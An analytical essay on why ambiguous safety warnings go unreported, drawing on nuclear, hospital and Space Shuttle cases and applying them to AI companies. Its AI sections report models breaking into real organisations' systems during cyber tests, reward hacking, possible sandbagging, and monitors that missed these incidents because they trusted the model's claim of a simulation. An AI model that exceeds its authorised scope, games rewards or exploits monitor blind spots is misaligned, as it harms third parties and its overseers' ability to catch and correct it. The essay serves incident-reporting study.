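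Plants do not have to report a scram that is part of a "preplanned sequence". During an ordinary shutdown, for example, operators may lower the power and then scram the reactor because the shutdown procedure includes that step. The argument for not reporting this scram was that here too the operators had followed a written procedure exactly.

NRC staff reviewed the case, and after further discussion the two sides agreed that it was reportable. The procedure was written in advance, but nobody had planned to use it that day. The breaker problem had forced the operators to act, so the scram was "event driven, not preplanned". The plant therefore had to report it both by phone and in writing.

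This gives the next shift manager a simple test, which is whether the staff expected the scram before something went wrong. The test also helps with other cases, such as an automatic scram during a planned shutdown, which is reportable if unexpected conditions caused it. The wording of the exception had not changed, but operators now had an example of how to read it. If the plant had privately decided that the scram was exempt and not called, the NRC might never have had the chance to disagree.

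### What counts as discovering a problem

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, asked the NRC in 2018 to amend the rule on prompt calls. In 2021 the agency's commissioners told staff to start work on a new rule for non-emergency events. To address some of the complaints sooner, the agency published *Event Report Guidelines*, Supplement 2, in 2024. The supplement adds guidance on one entry in the manual, which covers plants whose safety barriers are seriously degraded or that are in an unanalysed condition that significantly reduces safety.

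Operators often cannot tell at first whether a problem is this serious. They had been calling the NRC early, analysing the problem and then withdrawing the report, which took up both sides' time. Under the supplement, therefore, if staff cannot readily tell whether a serious condition exists, they "discover" it, and the reporting period starts, only when they complete an evaluation that confirms it.

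A case in both documents shows the effect. Staff at a shut-down reactor tested its fuel for leaks and found 4 confirmed and 12 suspected failures. They called the NRC because the damage seemed widespread. Further tests showed that the 12 suspected failures were not leaks. Radioactive material trapped in surface deposits had caused the odd readings, and the plant withdrew its report. The 2013 manual treats both the call and the withdrawal as proper. Under the supplement, the plant would not have needed to call while it was still evaluating the fuel.

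Waiting probably does little harm when the fuel is in a reactor that is already shut down. But under the new definition, the plant has to judge the problem before reporting it. The supplement sets no fixed deadline for the evaluation, though its pace should match the potential seriousness of the problem. A slow evaluation now delays the call to the NRC, which under the old practice would already have known about the problem and could have asked about progress.

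The supplement also leaves out the NRC's old policy of reporting when in doubt. It quotes the 1983 passage that leads up to the policy but stops one sentence before it. The NRC has not said that it abandoned the policy, but an operator who reads only the current guidance on this entry will not find it.

### Internal logs and the decision to report

Plants also record many problems that they never have to report. Workers enter these in a corrective action programme, an internal system for recording faults and tracking repairs. The threshold for an entry is low, and the worker who makes it does not have to decide whether the NRC needs to know. That decision is a separate step, typically governed by a procedure that lists the reporting criteria and makes the shift manager responsible for reports to the NRC. According to the NRC's training manual, when the criteria do not clearly settle the matter,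 the staff on shift will generally report and can withdraw the report later.

A plant does not have to tell the NRC about every breach of its technical specifications. For example, it does not have to report that staff performed a required test late if the equipment turns out to work. The NRC still expects the plant to record the breach internally and can audit the log. An inspector can therefore find events that a shift manager wrongly decided not to report, which would be much harder if the plant recorded only reportable events.

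Babcock & Wilcox had a stricter internal system in the 1970s. Federal law required suppliers to report substantial safety hazards, and employees who identified one had to file a form called a Preliminary Safety Concern, which their manager also had to sign. Before Three Mile Island, employees filed about 20 of these forms a year, and about one in five proved reportable.

The NRC's *Babcock & Wilcox NPGD/Possible Violation of 10 CFR Part 21* (1980) describes two gaps that engineers noticed in the company's safety calculations in late 1978, separate from the Davis-Besse warning. One was the lack of a formal analysis of a small leak with the main cooling pumps still running. The engineers wrote memos about the gaps, and some urged the company to do the missing calculations, but none of those interviewed had considered the problem serious enough to warrant a form.

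One supervisor told investigators that he wanted documentation of a hazard before he filed a form, because he didn't want to waste time. But no one had done the analysis that would have shown whether there was a hazard. A licensing engineer who received one of the memos did nothing with it, explaining that he would have expected an important problem to arrive as a Preliminary Safety Concern. The high threshold discouraged people from filing, and the lack of a form then reassured the memos' recipients.

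The narrow definition does not fully explain the failure to report. One engineer had suggested in writing that the company withhold the information from the NRC and the customer. He and his colleagues said they feared the agency would overreact to a technicality, perhaps by shutting plants down. They also said they saw no danger, which may well be true, but they had an obvious reason to tell an investigator that. Under the narrow definition, they could keep quiet without breaking the company's rules as they understood them.

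In November 1979 the company widened its criteria to include matters with "safety implications", a much lower threshold than a substantial hazard. That month, a service manager who had previously seen no need to file a form told investigators that he would certainly file one if the same facts arose again, citing the changed climate after Three Mile Island.

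## Why evaluation results, agent behaviour and misuse signals are hard to classify

Staff at an AI company who notice something odd usually have to start by working out what it is, whereas nuclear plant operators dealing with a failed battery charger know what has broken and how long they have to fix it. The same transcript can look like a bug, a legitimate exercise or a serious warning, and it often lacks the facts needed to tell which.

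### Unexpected evaluation results

An evaluation produces a score, such as the share of tasks that a model solved or the share of runs in which it did something harmful. If the score is much higher than testers expected, the model may have become more capable or more dangerous. But the grading software may have a bug, the model may have seen the answers in training, or the testers may have given it better tools than last time. The model may also have recognised the test and behaved differently. A surprisingly low score is just as ambiguous, because the model may be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

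Testers can check for some of these causes with little effort, by repeating the test with the old set-up or marking a sample of answers by hand. It is much harder to tell whether a model recognised the test. Anthropic ran into this problem after some of its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems in 2026, during cybersecurity tests that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. Anthropic (2026) later built a simulated version, a hacking exercise that a model could solve only by going outside the stated scope. In 150 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system or deceiving a person, 82% of the time. A newer model, Claude Opus 5, did so 31% of the time.

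In every harmful run, the model's written reasoning correctly treated the situation as fake in some way. The 82% could therefore reflect recklessness or, in part, how readily Mythos 5 concludes that it is in a simulation. Anthropic also warned that the rates were probably too high, because the automated auditor running the scenario tried to provoke misbehaviour.

To distinguish between the explanations, Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from particular points in the transcript of the real break-in and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This points to recklessness more than to honest confusion, but it took a research project to find out, and an engineer reading a strange result for the first time has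 no comparable evidence.

Developers publish some surprising results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In one result from 2026, Claude Fable 5 rationalised price-fixing in a business evaluation, although it had previously described the practice as unethical. A reader could reasonably have thought the model was just playing a business game to win. After the break-ins, Anthropic cited this result as an earlier example of the biased reasoning it had found in Mythos 5. The company had published the behaviour but, by its own account, had not been tracking biased reasoning closely until it analysed the incidents.

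A definition could make a result reportable whenever the score falls outside a range that the testers wrote down beforehand. Testers would not have to explain a jump before reporting it, but they would also have to report any grading bug that pushed a score outside the range. If the duty began only once the testers had ruled out bugs, they would file fewer reports, some of them weeks later. Neither version helps with a test on which models already score close to the maximum, because there is no room for a jump. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's own report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based evaluations of automated AI research have reached this point.

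### Agents that exceed their task

Whether an agent exceeded its task depends on the task's wording. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompts told Claude it had no internet access but set no limits on where it could look for its target. Claude's use of the internet therefore contradicted a factual statement in the prompts but arguably did not violate an instruction.

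One of the models, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the company it was attacking as real. In its written reasoning, it counted the company as part of the exercise because the company was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often.

Anthropic now asks outside testers to state the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries in every prompt. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) recommends writing "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording may restrain the agent, and it makes the event easier to classify because any connection now breaks an instruction. With the old wording, a reviewer has to work out what the prompt's writer meant. US federal guidance of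 October 2026 raises the same difficulty because it defines a control incident partly by whether the agent's action was "uninstructed".

The agent's reasons are even harder to establish than its instructions. In July, Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because Claude kept referring to a simulation in its reasoning. After the replay experiments, the company reclassified the break-ins as misalignment and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

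OpenAI has handled security incidents and misalignment through different processes, so a label based on an agent's motives could determine who hears of an event. Such labels can also change, as Anthropic's first one did. Anyone who read the transcripts could see that the agents had entered computers belonging to other people. A definition based on what an agent accessed could therefore apply on the first day, without waiting for research into its motives that might take months.

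Automated monitors also give conflicting results on such events. Anthropic replayed three of the incidents through two monitors that it had not used in the original tests. The auto-mode classifier checks each of a coding agent's actions before it happens, and the offline monitor reads transcripts afterwards.

| Model in the incident | Auto-mode classifier | Offline monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Would have blocked 66% of actions | Would have flagged about 1% of actions |
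| Claude Opus 4.7 | Would have blocked 55% of actions | Would have flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | Would have blocked 7% of actions | Would have flagged the run, but probably only because the model noted the harm itself |

The offline monitor missed Mythos 5 because it relied on the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the flag rate rose from 1% to about 50%. The auto-mode classifier allowed most of the internal model's actions, possibly because Anthropic had instructed it to allow intended hacking exercises and the run looked like one. Anthropic thought it was hard to tell from that run's transcript alone that any harm had occurred. A reviewer would need outside evidence, such as network logs or a record of who owned the server.

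### Signs of misuse

Misuse signals are hard to classify because they depend on who the user is and what they do next, and the company often knows neither. Suppose a user asks a chatbot which common medicines are dangerous together and how soon the symptoms would appear. A crime novelist, a pharmacology student, a worried parent or a poisoner could ask that question. The user can state a purpose, but a poisoner can also claim to be writing a novel.

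Hacking presents the same problem, because attackers and the people who test defences use many of the same techniques. Anthropic ran its cyber classifiers, which block prohibited hacking on its public models, over the transcripts of the three incidents. The classifiers triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), probably because the instructions described an offensive exercise. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, each classifier still flagged more than 40% of the turns. Many of those turns came before the models reached the internet, when they were doing what the testers had asked. The classifiers correctly detected hacking in those turns, but they could not determine that it was approved.

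Anthropic leaves these classifiers out of its cybersecurity evaluations because they would flag too much. An over-sensitive filter is tolerable on a public product, where a wrong flag only means a refused answer or an interrupted session. If every flag also had to go to a safety team, each wrong one would take up an employee's time and might expose an innocent user's conversation. A company therefore cannot simply reuse its blocking threshold for escalation.

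A definition based on topic, such as poisons, will include novelists doing research. One based on intent requires staff to infer a stranger's plans from text. A pattern across an account would be easier to observe, such as repeated attempts to get around refusals while the questions become more specific, though a persistent researcher might do the same. The rule could also depend on the company's own response, so that banning an account for suspected planning of violence automatically sends the case to a named person. This is easy to apply, but it misses anyone the company wrongly decided not to ban.

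Some failures are much easier to define. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August that it had overlooked a gap in a classifier for eleven months. The blog discusses the gap under chemical and biological risks. A list of suspicious user behaviour would not have helped if the classifier was failing to produce the signals. But staff can establish that a safeguard is not working, as they can with a standby pump that is out of service, without guessing anyone's intentions. A written rule could set how long the safeguard may be down before they must tell someone.

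### No written specification of normal operation

AI companies have no equivalent of a nuclear plant's technical specifications for their models. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how a model should behave, but mostly as principles to weigh against each other, and an engineer cannot check most of these principles against a log.

Some important warnings also seem too odd for anyone to have listed beforehand. In February 2026, Anthropic staff noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even when the task didn't mention one. They saw this as a sign of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without completing the task, and rolled back three days of training. This was good judgement, but an engineer elsewhere could have dismissed the same notes as a quirk of style.

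A model's behaviour also varies between runs. In one of the 2026 incidents, the internal research model stopped its attack when it identified the target as real. When Anthropic restarted the run from earlier points, the model continued the attack in most of the new runs. The company concluded that the original stop may have been lucky.

Rerunning a test may not confirm a worrying result, because the behaviour may not recur in every run. Opus 5 behaved harmfully in 31% of Anthropic's simulated runs. If the runs are independent, a tester who tried the scenario five times would have about a one in six chance (0.69⁵ ≈ 0.16) of seeing no harmful behaviour. A tester who saw none could close the ticket in good faith.

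AI developers also have far more events to classify than airlines or nuclear plants do. AINews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* describes an automated monitor that reviewed tens of millions of records of OpenAI's internal coding agents. Anthropic's software flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review in a single search for signs of internet access. That is over thirty times the number of reports that the European Union's central aviation database received in 2019. Most flagged transcripts are harmless and would never become reports, but a person or program still has to sort them.

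### Six runs in 141,006

After OpenAI disclosed its agents' breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Four of the six affected the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

At this rate, even a very good monitor would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it catches 99% of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags only 1% of the harmless ones (both figures are invented). It would produce about 0.01 × 141,000 = 1,410 false alarms and six real ones, so about one alert in 240 would be real. A reviewer could dismiss every alert without reading it and be right 99.6% of the time. Reviewing them all at ten minutes each would take about 236 hours, or six working weeks.

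Adding a second filter with the same accuracy would leave about 20 alerts, 6 of them real, if the two filters made independent mistakes. OpenAI uses four layers, which it outlined in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* (2026) explains that the company built the first layer to catch as much as possible and accepts some false alarms. A random 5% of the activity that this layer does not flag also goes to the next one, to check what the first layer misses. But it is hard to make the mistakes independent, because an agent's reasoning that convinces one reviewer that everything is a simulation may well convince the next.

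The figure of one in 23,500 also depends on which transcripts were searched. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident among them, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Seven in 481 million is one in 69 million, but the danger is not 3,000 times smaller, because the wider search took in large amounts of material that had little to do with hacking, including many non-cyber evaluations.

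The count also depends on the definition of an incident. The seven runs are those in which Claude entered someone else's system. When Anthropic checked its internal evaluations, it also found several misconfigurations that models had used without compromising any outside system. Counting these near misses would raise the rate, though Anthropic gives no number.

All seven dangerous runs occurred in tests built by one outside partner, where the internet connection was open by mistake. An alert from those tests deserved much more attention than the average suggests, but nobody knew the connection was open. A rule requiring staff to check every supposedly sealed test for an open connection, and to report any they found, could have revealed the fault before any agent used it.

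Poor detection is the main reason these events went unreported for months. For most evaluations, Anthropic had run automated reviews only on a sample of transcripts after the fact. The Office of US Representative Casar (2026) argues in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Yet when the company began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, it found suspicious transcripts the same day and all three incidents by the next day. The evidence had been in its files since April. OpenAI's case had given staff a description of what to search for, so a written definition might have helped with detection too.

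Reviewers can dismiss correct warnings even when problems are common. In spring 2026, Anthropic reviewed its training environments and found problems in more than 10% of them, so a flag had a good chance of being correct. Human reviewers had still dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which left faulty environments in training for longer. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

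### Capability thresholds and internal escalation

AI companies' best-known written thresholds concern what a model can do. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At "Critical", it must also have safeguards in place during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, oversees the framework and recommends safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also tie safeguards to capability thresholds, which Google DeepMind calls critical capability levels.

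A capability threshold helps a company decide whether a model is dangerous, but it isn't a test for whether an engineer should report an event. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, given the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A model could demonstrate this in a properly sealed test without causing any incident. The Claude models, by contrast, got into real companies' systems with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Those break-ins would have deserved a report even if the models had been far less capable.

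Several behaviours that staff are most likely to find alarming have no such threshold. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* distinguishes the framework's tracked categories, such as biology and cybersecurity, from its research categories, which OpenAI understands less well. The research categories include sandbagging, autonomous replication and bypassing safety mechanisms. An engineer who sees a model bypass a safeguard therefore cannot look up its severity in the framework.

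Experts disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold and what the developer must then do. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) describes a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first OpenAI model to reach High in cybersecurity. Critics said that OpenAI had omitted safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently for long periods, which it said the model had not shown. A junior engineer is unlikely to settle such a question from a transcript when specialists disagree about the wording of a published policy.

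OpenAI covers critical safety incidents in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has a section that runs from detection and triage to external reporting. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, potential incidents may come to light through automated monitoring, escalation by employees or user feedback. This tells employees that they can raise a concern, but not which events they must report.

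The closest thing to an aviation-style duty is a rule OpenAI announced after the Hugging Face breach, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). If automated monitoring identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

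The system appears to have worked at least once. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language news article, reports that in September the monitors took 15 minutes to detect that a model in training had reached the internet from a supposedly sealed environment. A person began reviewing the case three minutes later (both times come from OpenAI), and OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models.

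The rule depends on software to recognise a "likely violation", and it gives employees no instructions for handling a strange event that triggers no alarm. It also covers only the decision to pause. OpenAI's post gives no deadline for the three teams to inform the company's leaders or a regulator. Anthropic has promised "clear criteria for what we report and when we report it", but these are for publishing findings about its models' behaviour. An engineer deciding whether to tell her manager would need different criteria.

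## How an ambiguous warning stops inside a team

Outsiders cannot count the warnings that staff at an AI company notice and drop. Hospitals are easier to study, because researchers can reread a patient's records, find harm caused by treatment, and check whether anyone reported it. Investigators have also reconstructed, meeting by meeting, how engineers' doubts failed to stop two fatal Space Shuttle flights.

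A warning can stop with the person who sees an odd event. She may not recognise it as something people report. She may explain it away, remember similar oddities that turned out not to matter, or decide that raising it would cause her too much trouble. If she does raise it, whoever summarises her report may leave out her doubts, or nobody may connect it with similar warnings from other teams.

### Harm that staff did not see as reportable

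The HHS Office of Inspector General, the watchdog of the US health department, ran one of these searches for its report *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012). The office took a random sample of 780 patients who left hospital in October 2008 and were on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. It screened their records, and physicians examined the 420 cases that looked suspicious. They found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient, ranging from temporary harm that needed treatment to death. The office then asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems contained each event, and 189 hospitals answered for 293 of them.

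Staff had reported 40 of the 293 events, which gives a national estimate of 14%. For each unreported event, the hospital's administrators gave their view of why. They believed staff had not seen the event as reportable in 62% of all cases. In another 25%, staff commonly reported that type of event but had not done so this time.

Every hospital had a reporting system. Administrators at the 34 hospitals with a reported event said they expected staff to report any harm, and even circumstances that could lead to harm. None of the 34 kept a list of events that staff had to report. Even with an instruction to report everything, staff had to decide what counted as harm. They reported every patient fall in the sample, and falls need little interpretation and are often covered in hospital training on what to report. They reported only 1 of 17 events involving catheters, such as infections.

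Emergency staff in a Canadian hospital had the same difficulty. *Beliefs and perceptions of patient safety event reporting*, which draws on focus groups and interviews there, describes staff who did not know that guidelines defining safety events existed and who disagreed about what was reportable. One trainee doctor wondered, "What events do they not want to hear about?"

The American figures are good evidence that unclear definitions matter, but the reasons for not reporting came from administrators about two years after the events, not from the nurses and doctors who had stayed silent. Administrators may find it more comfortable to say that staff did not realise they should report an event than that they were afraid to. Even well-known definitions did not always lead to reporting. Five of the events were on a national list of serious reportable events that medical professionals widely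 recognise, and the hospitals' systems had captured none of them. However, five is a small number, and Medicare did not require hospitals to record these events internally.

### Explaining a warning away

The administrators gave these reasons for thinking that staff had not seen an event as reportable:

| Reason | Share of all 293 events |
|---|---|
| No visible error caused the event | 12% |
| It was an expected outcome or side effect | 12% |
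| It did little harm, or staff put it right | 11% |
| It was not on the hospital's mandatory reporting list | 9% |
| It happens often in hospitals | 8% |
| Symptoms appeared only after the patient went home | 5% |
| The patient had a history of similar events | 4% |
| No reason given | 2% |

In most of these cases, somebody probably noticed the event and had an explanation for it. The explanation may well have been correct, since some infections and bleeds are known risks of treatment. But a hospital can know that a treatment sometimes causes bleeding without knowing whether its patients are bleeding more often than they should.

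Lists can also discourage reporting, as the 9% shows. Some hospitals outside the 34 evidently had a list of reportable events, and staff apparently chose not to report an event because it wasn't on the list. European aviation law guards against this with catch-all clauses.

People can explain an event away even while reporting it. *Revealing the hidden harms in end-of-life care* examined 388 reports about injected medicines that staff had labelled as no-harm incidents. Of these, 107 (28%) described physical or psychological harm. The researchers attributed the mislabelling partly to different ideas of what harm means and partly to staff justifying medication errors afterwards.

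*Patients' perspectives on quality and patient safety failures* recounts what women in Australia who were injured by transvaginal mesh, a surgical implant, told an inquiry. They said individual clinicians could decide that a woman's symptoms were not real or that her injury was not preventable, and the hospital's safety specialists then never heard of the case or looked for its cause. These are the patients' accounts, but the arrangement would be risky even if every clinician had acted in good faith, because the people treating the patient also decided whether her injury counted as an event. An AI team has a similar conflict when it builds a test and then decides whether a strange result is a bug.

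Other people's calm can make an innocent explanation more convincing. In an experiment reported in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When two other people in the room ignored it on the experimenters' instructions, only 10% did. The students who didn't report the smoke later said they had decided it wasn't a fire and had taken it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, among other things.

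### Earlier oddities that came to nothing

An engineer's experience can also mislead her. Suppose 1% of odd events are serious and she has looked into 50 of them. There is a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) that none of the 50 was serious. If none was, she might reasonably conclude that odd events are always bugs.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how a whole organisation reached a similar conclusion. The Space Shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to contain hot gas in a joint of one of the booster rockets. Engineers had first found an eroded O-ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, although the design allowed for no erosion. They investigated, calculated that the joint could tolerate that much damage, and noted that a second ring provided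 a backup. When they found more damage after later flights, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted, and came to accept more.

Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. A departure from expected performance came to be accepted as normal through a series of documented decisions. In her account, engineers and managers mostly followed NASA's procedures and sincerely believed that the risk was acceptable. The warnings were mixed, because a flight without damage often followed one with damage. They were also weak and, by 1985, routine.

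The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, recommended not launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous flight. That flight had the worst leak past a seal. But a flight in warm weather had leaked too, and the engineers could not quantify the effect of cold. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it.

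Missing definitions do not explain this failure well, because NASA had formally classed the joint in 1982 as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In 1985 a NASA manager placed a written launch constraint on the joint, then waived it for every flight that followed. People who already had an acceptable explanation for the damage could set the threshold aside. The presidential commission on the accident concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position to accommodate a major customer. That is compatible with most of Vaughan's account, since managers under pressure to launch also had years of paperwork indicating that the joint was safe enough.

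Seventeen years later, a piece of insulating foam hit the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day, and the shuttle broke up on its return about two weeks later. Michael Roberto, Richard Bohmer and Amy Edmondson used the case in *Facing Ambiguous Threats* (2006), which is about signals that may or may not foretell harm. They argued that organisations usually react quickly to an obvious threat but tend to wait and see when a threat is ambiguous, and so waste the time when they could still investigate or prevent the harm.

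Foam had hit earlier shuttles without disaster. NASA used the term "in-family" for a problem it had experienced, analysed and understood, and managers treated the foam as a familiar maintenance matter. Such a category is risky because someone has to decide that a new event resembles the old ones before anyone has examined it. Engineers asked for images of Columbia's wing in orbit, but managers stopped the request. In 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when NASA normally expected proof that it was safe.

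### What it costs to raise a doubt

Research on employee silence suggests that many people keep quiet even about problems they consider important. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85% said they had at some point felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason was fear of being seen negatively, for instance as a troublemaker. The sample was small and came from ordinary office work, so the study is weak evidence of how often people suppress safety warnings.

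James Detert and Amy Edmondson's *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011) describes unspoken beliefs about when it is safe to speak up. One is that an employee needs solid data or a solution before raising a problem. This belief would stop most ambiguous warnings, because the observer lacks solid data. The Babcock & Wilcox supervisor who wanted documentation of a hazard before filing a form followed much the same rule.

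### When reporting looks worthwhile

Signal-detection theory, a standard model of decisions based on uncertain evidence, can show how strongly these personal consequences affect reporting. In the model, an engineer scores each odd event by how suspicious it looks. Serious events score higher on average, but some harmless ones score higher than some serious ones. The scores for serious and harmless events form two bell curves of equal width, and the sensitivity, d′, is the distance between their averages in standard deviations. If d′ = 1.5, the average serious event looks more suspicious than about 93% of harmless ones.

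The engineer can report a harmless event (a false alarm) or fail to report a serious one (a miss). Given the evidence, reporting is worthwhile if

probability that it is serious × cost of a miss > probability that it is harmless × cost of a false alarm.

Let p be the share of odd events that are serious. By Bayes' rule, the condition is the same as

likelihood ratio > ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

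The likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable the evidence is if the event is serious than if it is harmless. Suppose p is 1%, so that (1 − p)/p = 99. The costs in the table, like all the numbers in this example, are illustrative:

| Whose costs | Cost of a miss | Cut-off for the likelihood ratio | Serious events reported | Harmless events reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's | 1,000 false alarms | 99/1,000 ≈ 0.1 | 99% | 79% |
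| The engineer's own | 10 false alarms | 99/10 = 9.9 | 22% | 1% |

Given the consequences for the company, she should report even when the evidence is almost ten times more typical of a harmless event than of a serious one. But she waits until it is almost ten times more typical of a serious event, because she is weighing the consequences for herself.

Of 10,000 unusual events, 100 are serious. The company's cut-off produces reports of 99 serious events and nearly 7,800 false alarms, so about one report in 80 is real. The engineer's cut-off produces reports of 22 serious events and about 110 false alarms, so one in six is real. A manager who judges staff by the proportion of their reports that turn out to be real would prefer the second result, even though 78 serious events go unreported.

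A vague reporting rule shifts much of the blame for a false alarm from the company to the engineer, even when the evidence she sees is the same. If the rule says "report any connection outside the test environment" and the connection proves harmless, the person who wrote the rule is responsible for the false alarm. If the rule says "report significant risks", she is the one who claimed that the risk was significant, and her lead and the triage team can see that she was wrong. The vague rule also makes silence safer for her, because she can later say that the event did not seem significant. Under the specific rule, anyone who reads the log can check whether she should have reported it.

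The model can also be used to separate this problem from poor detection. If better tools doubled d′ to 3, an engineer with the same personal costs would report 77% of serious events instead of 22%. Replacing her costs with the company's would raise that share further without any new evidence, but it would also bring thousands of false alarms. Past experience with harmless events may also lead her to underestimate how many are serious. If she believes that only 0.1% of odd events are serious when the true share is 1%, she reports just 77% of the serious ones, even with the company's costs.

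Nobody does this arithmetic while reading a transcript, and the harm of a false alarm relative to a missed incident could be very different in practice. A triage team that received 79% of all harmless oddities might start dismissing reports unread, which would make each extra false alarm more harmful than the last. The company's best cut-off is therefore probably higher than 0.1. The formula also leaves out the consequences a reporter may face for a correct report. A nurse who reports her own error may fear being right much more than raising a false alarm.

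### Losses on the way up

When a team summarises a warning for outsiders, the team's doubts can get lost. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage to its wing with a method based on tests with small pieces of material. In the heading of their key slide, they wrote that the test data indicated conservatism, meaning that the method would tend to overestimate damage. Near the bottom, they noted that the foam that hit the wing had a volume of 1,920 cubic inches, against 3 in the tests, which made it 640 times the size of anything the method had been tested on. The investigation board thought it easy to see how a senior manager could read the slide without realising that lives were at stake.

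Warnings can also end up in separate files. Of the 40 events that staff reported in the 2012 hospital study, 11 went into departmental systems, such as infection logs. Central safety staff learnt of most of these only from periodic summaries. One nurse entered a pressure sore in a wound log, and the safety staff could not see the entry until the end of the month. Hospitals left 12 of the 40 events uninvestigated because administrators suspected that they were isolated and unlikely to recur. That is hard to judge when about a quarter of the reports are in other databases. Similarly, the memos about Davis-Besse came from engineers at different organisations who analysed the same danger separately.

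Because losses compound from level to level, the chance that a warning reaches the top depends heavily on how likely each level is to pass it on. With four levels, that chance is 0.7⁴ ≈ 24% if each passes on the warning with probability 0.7, and 81% if the probability is 0.95. These probabilities are again illustrative.

The calculation is exact if 0.7 is the share of warnings reaching each level that the level passes on. A survey of managers would instead measure the share that each level would pass on if it saw every original warning. If 0.7 is that share, the calculation assumes that the levels' decisions are independent. They probably aren't, because managers at every level are more likely to be alarmed by a vivid warning than by a vague one.

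Suppose half the warnings are vivid and each level passes on 95% of them, while the other half are ambiguous and each level passes on 45%. The average is still 70%, but 43% of all warnings now reach the top instead of 24%. Nearly all of these are vivid, because 81% of the vivid warnings get through and only 4% of the ambiguous ones do. A company that tests its escalation process with an obvious staged break-in would therefore learn little about the warnings it is most likely to lose.

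### Different answers about the same event

Hospitals seemed to be catching more patient harm when the HHS Office of Inspector General repeated its hospital study. The repeat study, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), examined harm to Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 154 hospitals gave information about 266 events. They had captured 94 of them (35%) and missed 49%. The office could not tell whether they had captured the remaining 16%.

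The drop from 86% of events missed to 49% probably overstates the improvement. The first study concentrated on incident reporting systems, while the second counted events captured by any surveillance system. The second figure would also rise to 65% if hospitals had missed all the unclear cases. Most of the captured events were found by reviewing medical records or monitoring patients in real time, so staff may not have become much better at recognising what to report.

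Definitions were still the largest reported problem. According to the hospitals' explanations in TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported*, staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm. They could not distinguish another 20% from the patient's underlying illness, which is closer to a failure of detection. For 16% (18% in Fierce Healthcare's account), the hospital did not normally record events of that kind. Only 8% were events the hospital said its systems should have caught.

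Hospitals also used different definitions of harm, so staff at one might have to report an event that staff at another could ignore. Several hospitals required reports only for the most serious harm, according to *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* in Becker's Hospital Review. In 2012, the Inspector General's office recommended a common list of potentially reportable events, and in 2025 it recommended shared definitions and a common classification of harm. The two federal agencies responsible agreed to the 2025 recommendation but have not yet carried it out.

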